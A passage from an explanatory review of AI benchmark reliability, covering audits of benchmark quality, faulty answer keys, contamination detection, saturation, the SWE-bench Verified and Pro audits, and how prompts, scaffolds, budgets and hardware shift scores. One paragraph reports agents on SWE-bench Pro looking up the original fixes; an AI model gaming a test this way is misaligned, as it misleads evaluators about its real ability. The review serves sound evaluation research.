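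The review can't support conclusions this strong, because the experts read the papers but didn't test the benchmarks. GSM8K fell short on six of the eight recommendations and was still judged generally valid. The charge of overselling also fits the data poorly. The experts judged that a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition in 435 of 453 answers, and their agreement on this question was high (0.85). If people oversell benchmark results, they may do it mostly in product announcements and news reports. Drawing on the review and related work, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reaches the milder conclusion that scores remain useful evidence but need careful interpretation.

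The experts counted a benchmark as having some evidence of validity if its developers made a case for it, for example by stating that its design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. The 53.4% of benchmarks that met this standard are therefore not necessarily valid.

Checking whether a benchmark measures what it is named for requires running models on it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped by the concept each was meant to measure. They compared how the benchmarks ranked the models to look for convergent and discriminant evidence.

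Safety tests of the same concept often agreed only weakly with each other. A buyer therefore can't swap one for another, but the disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is bad. They may use different but defensible definitions, as the security team and the clinicians did. Capability tests of different concepts often agreed as closely as tests of the same one. These tests may measure the same thing under different names, or stronger models may tend to be stronger at everything, in which case even perfect tests of separate abilities would produce similar rankings.

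The most worrying result concerns BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Developers often report accuracy on it as their only measure of bias when they release a commercial model. Desai and colleagues found that its rankings of models matched those of reasoning tests more closely than those of other bias tests. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by improving its reasoning without reducing its bias.

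### Audits of well-known benchmarks and of the wider system

Bean and colleagues gave every benchmark equal weight, however widely it was used. They left out benchmarks published in specialist journals and those that companies released without peer review, though nearly half of the papers they included had at least one author from industry. It is hard to say which way leaving out the company benchmarks biases the results, because peer review may exclude poor benchmarks, but large companies can afford to make more careful ones.

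*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier audit, concentrated on benchmarks in common use. It assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. At least two members of the team scored each benchmark 0, 5, 10 or 15 on each criterion and had to agree on the result. The team considered an average of 10 reasonably good. The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design but only 6.2 for implementation, which includes providing working code and data. For 17 benchmarks, the makers provided no easy-to-run script for replicating their results. For 14, they had neither repeated their tests on the same model nor reported any uncertainty.

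MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that was then used almost universally, came last with 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Developers reported results on both when announcing new models and didn't mention the difference in quality. Reuel and colleagues left construct validity out of their scores because judging it would take experts in each subject. GPQA's good score therefore shows that it is well documented and usable, but doesn't show that it is valid. The criteria also carry equal weight, so a benchmark's makers could raise its score by adding a contact address and comments in the code.

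Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked beyond individual benchmarks. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and grouped their criticisms into nine areas:

- poor data collection and documentation
- weak construct validity
- neglect of social context
- narrow scope, with most tests using English text
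- commercial pressure
- gaming of results
- benchmarks that become standard through habit and citation
- tests that models outgrow
- risks that nobody has foreseen

An audit of existing benchmarks would not reveal some of these problems. One study in the review compared what doctors and nurses wanted from AI with the available medical benchmarks, and found none for the tasks they most urgently requested. Another study, of 3,765 benchmarks, found that only a small minority were widely adopted. Popularity is also a poor sign of quality, since a benchmark may spread simply because a successful model was released with it. Eriksson and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to rely on citation counts. They conclude that policymakers can't yet use benchmarks as their main assurance that AI is safe, and call for standard methods of judging which benchmarks to trust.

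Their review can't show how common these problems are. They followed citations from well-known critiques and kept only papers whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarking, so a benchmark that worked well had little chance of appearing. They also take their figures on replication and repeated testing from *BetterBench*, so the two audits count as one source on those points.

Reviews of particular kinds of benchmark have found more specific gaps. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that their makers had specified in advance. For 79%, the main result was a pass rate or something similar. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less serious harms. On the others, a model that occasionally insults people could score the same as one that occasionally explains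 how to make a weapon. *BenchMarker* (2026) surveyed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice tests and found that 23% reported no quality control. In some of these cases, the makers had taken questions from human exams and assumed that the questions were sound.

### Has practice improved?

The newest benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' sample date from 2024, and nobody appears to have applied their codebook to later ones. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) is the closest to an update, with an audit of papers from 2024 to 2026. Among 227 papers that compared systems using an LLM judge, 45.8% reported some kind of uncertainty and 19.8% stated whether the authors had run the evaluation more than once. The difference between this 45.8% and Bean and colleagues' 16.0% may not reflect progress, because Anand's sample wasn't limited to papers that introduce benchmarks, and the share reporting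 uncertainty ranged from 46% to 67% across different codings of the papers.

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) used a language model to classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a benchmark. Between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share that tested agents rose from 9.0% to 28.3%, and the share that used an LLM judge rose from 25.8% to 40.3%. The share that used direct scoring by people fell from 9.8% to 4.7%. Wang checked that the papers belonged in the sample but not that the model had labelled them correctly, although an error rate of 5% would be too small to explain the increases for agents and LLM judges.

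Papers on agent benchmarks have more to describe than papers on lists of questions, because results can depend on the tools, the software environment and the computing budget. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi, 2026), a pilot audit, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. Four papers on older, fixed benchmarks averaged 0.66, while eight on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. None of the eight disclosed what it cost to run the models, and none fully specified the software environment. Twelve papers are too few to establish a trend, but the missing details help explain the problem that prompted the audit, which is that readers can't tell why two teams report different scores for the same model on the same agent benchmark.

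## Test items: wrong answer keys, leaked questions and tests that have become too easy

Most of the audits above assessed what benchmark makers wrote about their tests. Checking the questions themselves takes longer, because someone has to answer them again.

### Where items come from

Benchmark makers either have items written or collect them from existing material such as exams, websites and software projects. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe how their company, Scale AI, had people write GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems designed to match the GSM8K benchmark. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps to solve. A reviewer checked it, and then another person solved it without seeing the intended answer. If the two answers differed,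 the team discarded the problem. Only 1,419 of the 2,108 problems passed this independent check, and a final audit removed 44 more. A benchmark made without such a check may therefore contain many disputable answers, even if its questions need only basic arithmetic.

Collected items are cheaper than items written for the test and often more realistic, but they weren't designed as test questions, and their answers may already be online. Test makers also have to decide what to sample from. A coding test drawn from twelve software projects represents only those projects, and other software may be quite different.

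### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. A model that answers every question correctly will score only 95%. These errors hardly matter while the best models score 50%, because they can account for at most 50 of the 500 answers marked wrong. For a model that scores 93%, they could account for 50 of the 70 answers marked wrong.

Wrong answer keys can also rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. Model A correctly answers 931 of the 950 questions with sound keys and all 50 of the others. It has answered 981 questions correctly, but it scores 931. Model B correctly answers 912 of the 950, and on 20 of the other 50 it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Even if B answers the remaining 30 correctly, it has answered only 942 questions correctly, yet it scores 932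 and beats A. B might match the wrong keys because it shares a misconception with the person who wrote them, or because its training data included them. A model that answered every question correctly would score 95% on this test, so a score of 97% should make people suspicious.

In a coding benchmark, the answer key is usually a set of automatic tests that run the model's code. These tests can be too strict and reject correct code, or too lenient and accept code that doesn't work. A benchmark with both faults may still produce a plausible average score.

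An assumed error rate of 5% is realistic and may even be low. The research group Epoch AI, on its page about the coding test *SWE-bench Verified*, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% for that test, and later audits of the test and its successor found much higher rates. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found documented quality problems in 40 of 60 language model benchmarks, though that count includes contamination and ambiguous questions as well as wrong answer keys.

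### Leaked questions

One GSM8K problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. The answer is 624. A model's score on this problem could be too high for several reasons:

- Its training data contained the problem, word for word, with the answer.
- Its training data contained a translation, or a version about Maria and her postcards.
- Its training data contained a worked solution without the question. In coding tests, this might be a project's release notes.
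- The model found the answer during the test, for instance by searching the web.
- The developer tried forty ways of training the model and kept the one with the best GSM8K score. Nothing leaked, but the choice favoured whatever happens to work on GSM8K. This slow overfitting builds up as developers reuse a test.

(Scientists who use machine learning in their own research have a related problem, known as leakage, which "Classifications of what goes wrong in evaluations" covers.)

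Each method of detecting contamination has a blind spot.

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Search the training data for runs of words that also occur in the test | Paraphrases and translations |
| Similarity of meaning | Turn texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are close, and look for neighbours of test items | Leaked solutions that don't resemble the question |
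| Rewording | Check whether the model favours the original wording over a paraphrase | Models that have seen paraphrases too |
| Slot guessing | Hide one option of a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it | Exposure to the question without its options |
| Recall probes | Prompt the model to recite an item or its solution | Memories that the prompts don't bring out |
| Training dates | Compare models trained before and after the test became public | Small effects, because newer models also tend to be better |
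| Cross-benchmark shift | Check whether scores on one test rise after its release by more than scores on another | Contamination that affects both tests |
| Fresh items | Write new items of equal difficulty and compare the scores | Exposure that doesn't change the score |

The first two methods require access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often use them to clean that data before training. Slow overfitting leaves no leaked text to find, so only the last two methods can detect it.

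Slot guessing can also raise false alarms. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied it to three leading models. The models guessed the hidden option much less often on newly generated questions than on three older benchmarks. They still sometimes guessed it on the new questions, which could not have been leaked, probably because some sets of options follow a pattern that a model can continue.

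GSM1k is the best-known use of fresh items. Comparing scores on GSM1k and GSM8K works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so Zhang and colleagues checked this in several ways. People who tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets.

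Other models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Scores fell for the Phi and Mistral families at almost every model size, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. However, differences in this probability explained only about a third of the variation in the drops (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Even models whose scores fell could do arithmetic, as Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

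The leading models may have avoided a drop in score because their developers cleaned the training data better, or because a model that can do the arithmetic gains little from having seen the answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

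In its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported finding most question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, in the model's training data. Anthropic altered 100 items so that the correct answer changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. This makes a large effect of memorisation unlikely, although the altered items may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small one. Anthropic also found many images from another test, MMMU-Pro, in the training data, and left that test's score out because it couldn't easily write equivalent variants.

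Contamination may still be a problem despite these results. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), published in November, reports that it worsened sharply within a month and now affects base models, which have been through only the first, general stage of training. However, a recall probe can show only that a model was exposed to test questions, not that its score is inflated.

### Tests that have become too easy

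Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is better. Two models that score 60% and 50% on 1,000 questions may differ on several hundred of them, but two that score 96% and 95% can differ on at most 90. If the answer key is wrong on 50 questions, those errors could account for many of the differences between the two high-scoring models.

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are indistinguishable but low, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may still separate from the rest. To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the first and fifth scores on a leaderboard by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance would produce. They then convert this ratio, R,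 into a saturation index, exp(−R²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error.

Akhtar and colleagues found an index of at least 0.7, which they count as high or very high saturation, in 29 of their 60 benchmarks. The index doesn't check whether scores are near the maximum, so this count can include benchmarks where scores have only stagnated. The index also depends heavily on how questions are counted. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers replace the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 500 questions counts as having about 22. If the top model scores 81% on that test and the fifth scores 78%, the index is 0.94, or very high saturation. With all 500 questions counted, it would be 0.25, or low.

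When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, but their order changed little (a correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated. Its finding that larger tests resist saturation better also follows partly from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

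Saturation affected 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that chance could explain. When the analysis considered all the factors together, age and test size had the most consistent effects. Benchmarks built by experts seemed to last longer before saturating than others of a similar age. Benchmarks with open-ended questions lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones.

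A test is saturated when the best models all get nearly everything right. If the test is valid, those models have mastered the task, and a buyer who needs only that task can choose the cheapest of them. Saturation becomes a problem when people keep using the scores to rank models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of toxic language. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but it was still in wide use after 2024.

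### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. It uses problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model receives a report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must fix the problem. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. Many of these tests rejected correct repairs, so in 2024 OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the problems, with three people checking each. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified, and AI developers soon reported scores on it with almost every major model release.

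In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that its researchers wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts.

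The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior beyond what the report described, such as repairs to two other faults that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. The remaining 5.1% had other faults. In total, about 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the 500 in the whole test, and there may be more among the 362 that nobody re-examined. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole test because OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with.

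OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per problem, trying different ways to draw out what they remembered. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash recited the exact code change when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI published examples but no count, so its post doesn't show how much of any score came from memory. The best hint that memory affected scores is a case where the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the project had added this setting at about that time.

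Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. That leaves about 30 failures, so the model must have passed more than 50 of the 82 problems that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible. Either many of those problems were solvable, or the model had learned what the hidden tests required.

Anthropic considered whether memorisation explained its new model's gains and concluded that it didn't. It used a Claude model to estimate how likely each solution was to be a memorised copy of the original, then removed the problems whose solutions looked memorised. At its main setting, this removed 8–15% of each of three SWE-bench tests, and the new model's lead over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead had been 13.1 points before the removal. The check would miss a solution that relied on a memorised requirement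 like `edit_only` but whose code differed from the original. The result is therefore decent evidence that the model had improved, but weaker evidence that its 93.9% score was accurate.

Press (2026), a co-creator of SWE-bench, denies that the benchmark is contaminated, because models at first scored about 0% even though the answers were already public. This shows that early models couldn't simply recite the solutions, but it doesn't rule out recitation by later models, and OpenAI has published examples of them doing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI might have had a strategic motive, because contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. But the test problems are public, so anyone who distrusts OpenAI can repeat the audit.

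OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test by Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presented an audit of 100 tasks. The audit found many tests that barely checked the required function, and one that only an incorrect solution could pass. In May, the company Datacurve used an LLM judge to examine 30 of the tasks. It found that the tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, so it had a commercial interest in this result.

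In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* confirmed that many SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the test). Human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI named no replacement, but asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically as tests.

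### Repairs, and what secrecy costs

The easiest protection is a canary string, a unique marker included with the test questions, but it works only if developers check their training data for it and nobody copies the questions without it. It can't protect a test like SWE-bench, because the original code and its fixes were already online without the marker before the test existed.

Replacing questions regularly gives leaks less time to spread. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes LiveBench, whose makers add new problems every month. But if a score rises from 70% in March to 75% in June, the newer questions may just be easier. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that comparing results across versions requires running the same models on both. He did this for two versions of a test from the evaluator METR that measures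 how long a task a model can complete. Across seven models, a doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so joining the two sets of results without adjustment would have misstated the rate of progress. Seven models are too few to link the versions precisely, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 23 to 31.

A third repair is to keep the questions private. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, has a public leaderboard but releases only sample questions that aren't in the test. GSM1k's problems were also private, but to test commercial models on them, Scale AI still had to send them to the models' developers' servers. It held back extra problems so it could check later whether the others had leaked.

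In July 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme (NIST, 2026). Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them on sequestered data, which never leaves its control. Other organisations can contribute a dataset and a task, and in return they learn how leading models perform on it. NIST plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with only three tasks, on quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, and with results from a single model. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that the results shouldn't be expected to hold for other data.

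Keeping test questions private should prevent them from leaking into training data, but private tests can still saturate. Developers who see their score after each submission can also slowly overfit to the questions without reading them. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private tests, but only four of their 60 tests were private, too few to settle the question.

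The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't find the mistakes. A forum user could expose SWE-bench Pro's faults within a day of OpenAI's recommendation because the tasks were public. If 30% of the answers in a secret test's key were wrong, only the institution running the test could find out, and model developers who suspected an error couldn't prove it.

Outsiders can still do some checking of a private test. Scale AI promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%, so that outsiders could check old results once the test had lost its value. An institution could also publish each model's result on each item while keeping the questions private, which would let outsiders look for items that weak models pass and strong ones fail. Such items often have a wrong key (the item difficulty models in "Estimating underlying abilities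 from many tests" make this search more systematic). Somebody with access would still need to read the suspicious questions and correct the key.

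## Running a test and getting the same result again

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the benchmark with one scaffold and 78% with another. The model and the tasks were the same, so the difference came from the protocol. Even when a benchmark has sound items and a correct answer key, a model's score depends on the prompts, settings, tools and budget, so anyone checking the score has to recreate them.

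### How each choice affects the score

On simple question-and-answer tests, the wording of the prompt matters less than it used to. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four programs that run GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA. The programs word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance could explain that spread.

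Small open models seem to be more sensitive to how they are run. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine of them on three mathematics tests and found that temperature alone changed accuracy by up to 15 points, and top_p, a setting that rules out unlikely words, by up to 8. Those are the largest effects among 27 combinations of model and test, and two of the tests had only 30 and 40 questions, so typical effects are smaller. Models trained to follow instructions also did worse when the harness left out the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply.

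Many developers now let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse company data, each increase in effort raised the scores of the GPT-6 and Claude models, and going from high to extra-high added 1.9 to 11.5 points. But *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, found that going from low to high effort raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The set of tasks a model solves can also change more than its total score does. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed, and the net loss of three could easily be chance.

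*HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) shows how hard it can be to measure the effect of a model's effort level. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out a particle physics analysis three times at each of four effort levels. At low effort, it never scored above 11% of what an expert's analysis achieved. Its averages at medium, high and max effort were 36%, 49% and 38%, but the three medium runs ranged from 8% to 89%, so the experiment can't show which of these three levels is best.

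Giving two models the same effort setting doesn't put them under equal conditions. In *TaxoBench* (2026), a test of research agents, Grok-4 used an average of 924 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at the high setting, while Qwen3.8-Max used 12,797. Grok-4 used slightly more tokens at its lowest setting, 970, than at the high one.

An agent's results also depend on how many tokens it may use in total. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual on the main ones. AISI summarised the results in *More compute, more capability*. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations,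 every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

The token budget can also change how fast AI seems to be progressing. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. That estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. However, the harness in these tests signalled when a model had succeeded, and models could keep trying until they did. Real hackers usually know whether an attack has worked, but a model that summarises contracts gets no such signal, so a larger budget might help it much less.

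Tools can raise a score by making the task easier than intended. The company Cursor found that agents on SWE-bench Pro were often looking up the original fixes. When it sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, so a drop of only 14 points suggests that it could have solved most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

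Scaffolds have produced some of the largest differences. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. CORE-Bench, the benchmark on which Opus 4.5 got its two scores, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers by rerunning their code. HAL's team tried four models with both its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code.

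| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 came first with CORE-Agent and last with Claude Code. The team doesn't know why. The newer models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or it may be that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, hinder stronger ones. Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code, and that run was also cheaper, at $87 compared with $169 with CORE-Agent, according to HAL's pages for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*.

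A specialised product doesn't always outperform a general-purpose scaffold, though. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two products with METR's general-purpose scaffolds on long tasks. Opus 4.5 did about equally well with Claude Code and with ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. GPT-5 did no better with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's scaffold, and possibly a little worse. METR suspects this is partly because people usually check in on these products as they work, whereas its tests have no user. GPT-5, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to reply.

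Finally, scores can depend on which company serves the model, especially for open models, which many companies host. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts and got different scores on GPQA-Diamond. Some hosts rejected requests when they were busy, cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. In one case, the effort setting did not reach the host, and gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. The interface an evaluator uses to connect to a model can affect scores even more. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer service agents, between its own interface and the standard one.

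### Bringing out ability without inflating it

Most of these choices can make a model look weaker than it is, so evaluators do elicitation work before the real test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as asking the model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line, and generating several answers and keeping the best. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have. A safety evaluator who skips this work may call a model harmless when a more patient attacker could make it dangerous.

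Elicitation includes fixing failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability, such as a crashed server. METR (2024) distinguishes these spurious failures from real ones. Evaluators may fix spurious failures even during the final test. They should try to prevent real failures beforehand by improving their prompts and scaffold, but any that still happen in the final test count as failures.

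The opposite danger is tuning the prompt on the same items she reports results for. Suppose she tries 20 equally good prompts on her hundred contracts. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 2 points, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be nearly 4 points too high. She will then report this lucky score as the effect of a good prompt. She may also overfit the prompt to those contracts.

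The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the items into three groups that don't overlap.

- An **exploratory set** of perhaps two to five items, on which the evaluator experiments by hand and reads the answers closely.
- A **tuning set**, usually 70–80% of the items, on which she compares prompts and settings.
- An **evaluation set**, the remaining 20–30%, which she leaves unopened until she has finished tuning and uses only for the result she reports.

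In the contract example, she could explore on 5 contracts, tune on 70 and report results for 25. If a prompt did well in tuning only by luck, the luck probably won't carry over to the 25. The smaller final test is less precise, because each contract counts for four percentage points. The International Network presents its percentages as a starting point and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. With 10,000 contracts, she could tune on a few hundred and keep the rest.

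The division fails if near-copies of one contract end up in different groups. It also fails if she changes the prompt after a disappointing final result and runs the final test again, because she is then tuning on the evaluation set.

### The same conditions or the best conditions?

An evaluator comparing two models can give both the same prompt and scaffold, but these may happen to suit one model better. She can also look for the best conditions for each, though she may do this more skilfully for the model she knows better. The International Network recommends scoring every model the same way and choosing the prompts and settings according to what the evaluator wants to know. A company that will use one fixed prompt whichever model it buys should test with that prompt. An institute investigating whether a model could help somebody attack a power station needs to test it under the conditions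 where it performs best.

Other researchers standardise some parts of the test setup and tune others. Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest tuning temperature and top_p for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at equal token budgets over a wide range, since any single budget may favour one generation. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold good enough for comparing models, but would use leading products to measure what the best AI can do. It warns that customising the scaffold for each model can become optimising for the test.

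HAL's team had assumed that one scaffold could serve many models fairly, but after the CORE-Bench result it began considering scaffolds suited to particular models. That result is a strong argument against relying on a single scaffold, though METR's comparison suggests that the choice of scaffold matters little on some tests. Evaluators who have the budget could give every model the same number of tuning attempts on the same tuning items, and also run all the models on a common scaffold. If both methods rank the models in the same order, the choice between them hardly matters. If the order changes, as it did on CORE-Bench, the evaluator should attribute each score to the combination of model and scaffold, not to the model alone.

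Some leaderboards already rank combinations, such as one from Snorkel AI that lists a model, a harness, an effort level and a version number in each row. On the strictest measure, GPT-6 Astra solved 16.33% of the test's checkpoints at extra-high effort and 14.80% at medium effort, which cost about a third as much. The two runs used different versions of Codex, so readers can't attribute the difference to effort.

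### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next word, it often gives different answers to the same question because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it rounds 1,238 to 1,240. Real computers keep many more digits, but the order of addition still changes their results slightly. When two possible next words are almost equally probable, a tiny change can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different.

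What changes the order is usually other people's requests, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would produce the same answers. But users can't control how busy it is, so to them the variation looks random. (A common explanation had been that the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines points out that the usual software for running language models hardly ever depends on this.)

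To test its explanation, Thinking Machines asked an open Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The researchers then replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the replacement software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, though the team had made little effort to speed it up.

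The experiment demonstrates the cause convincingly, but it measured differences in text, which change a score only if some answers switch between right and wrong. Agents' scores evidently do change between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Removing the randomness makes a result easier to check but not more representative, because a model that gets a question right in 60% of ordinary runs would then get it either always right or always wrong.

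The hardware can also affect the score. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics contest, differed by up to 8 points. They averaged over several runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out on such a short test.

An agent's score can also depend on the computer it works on, which is part of the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark specifies how much memory and processing power each task should get. Anthropic's system shut down any task that exceeded its allowance even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it briefly.

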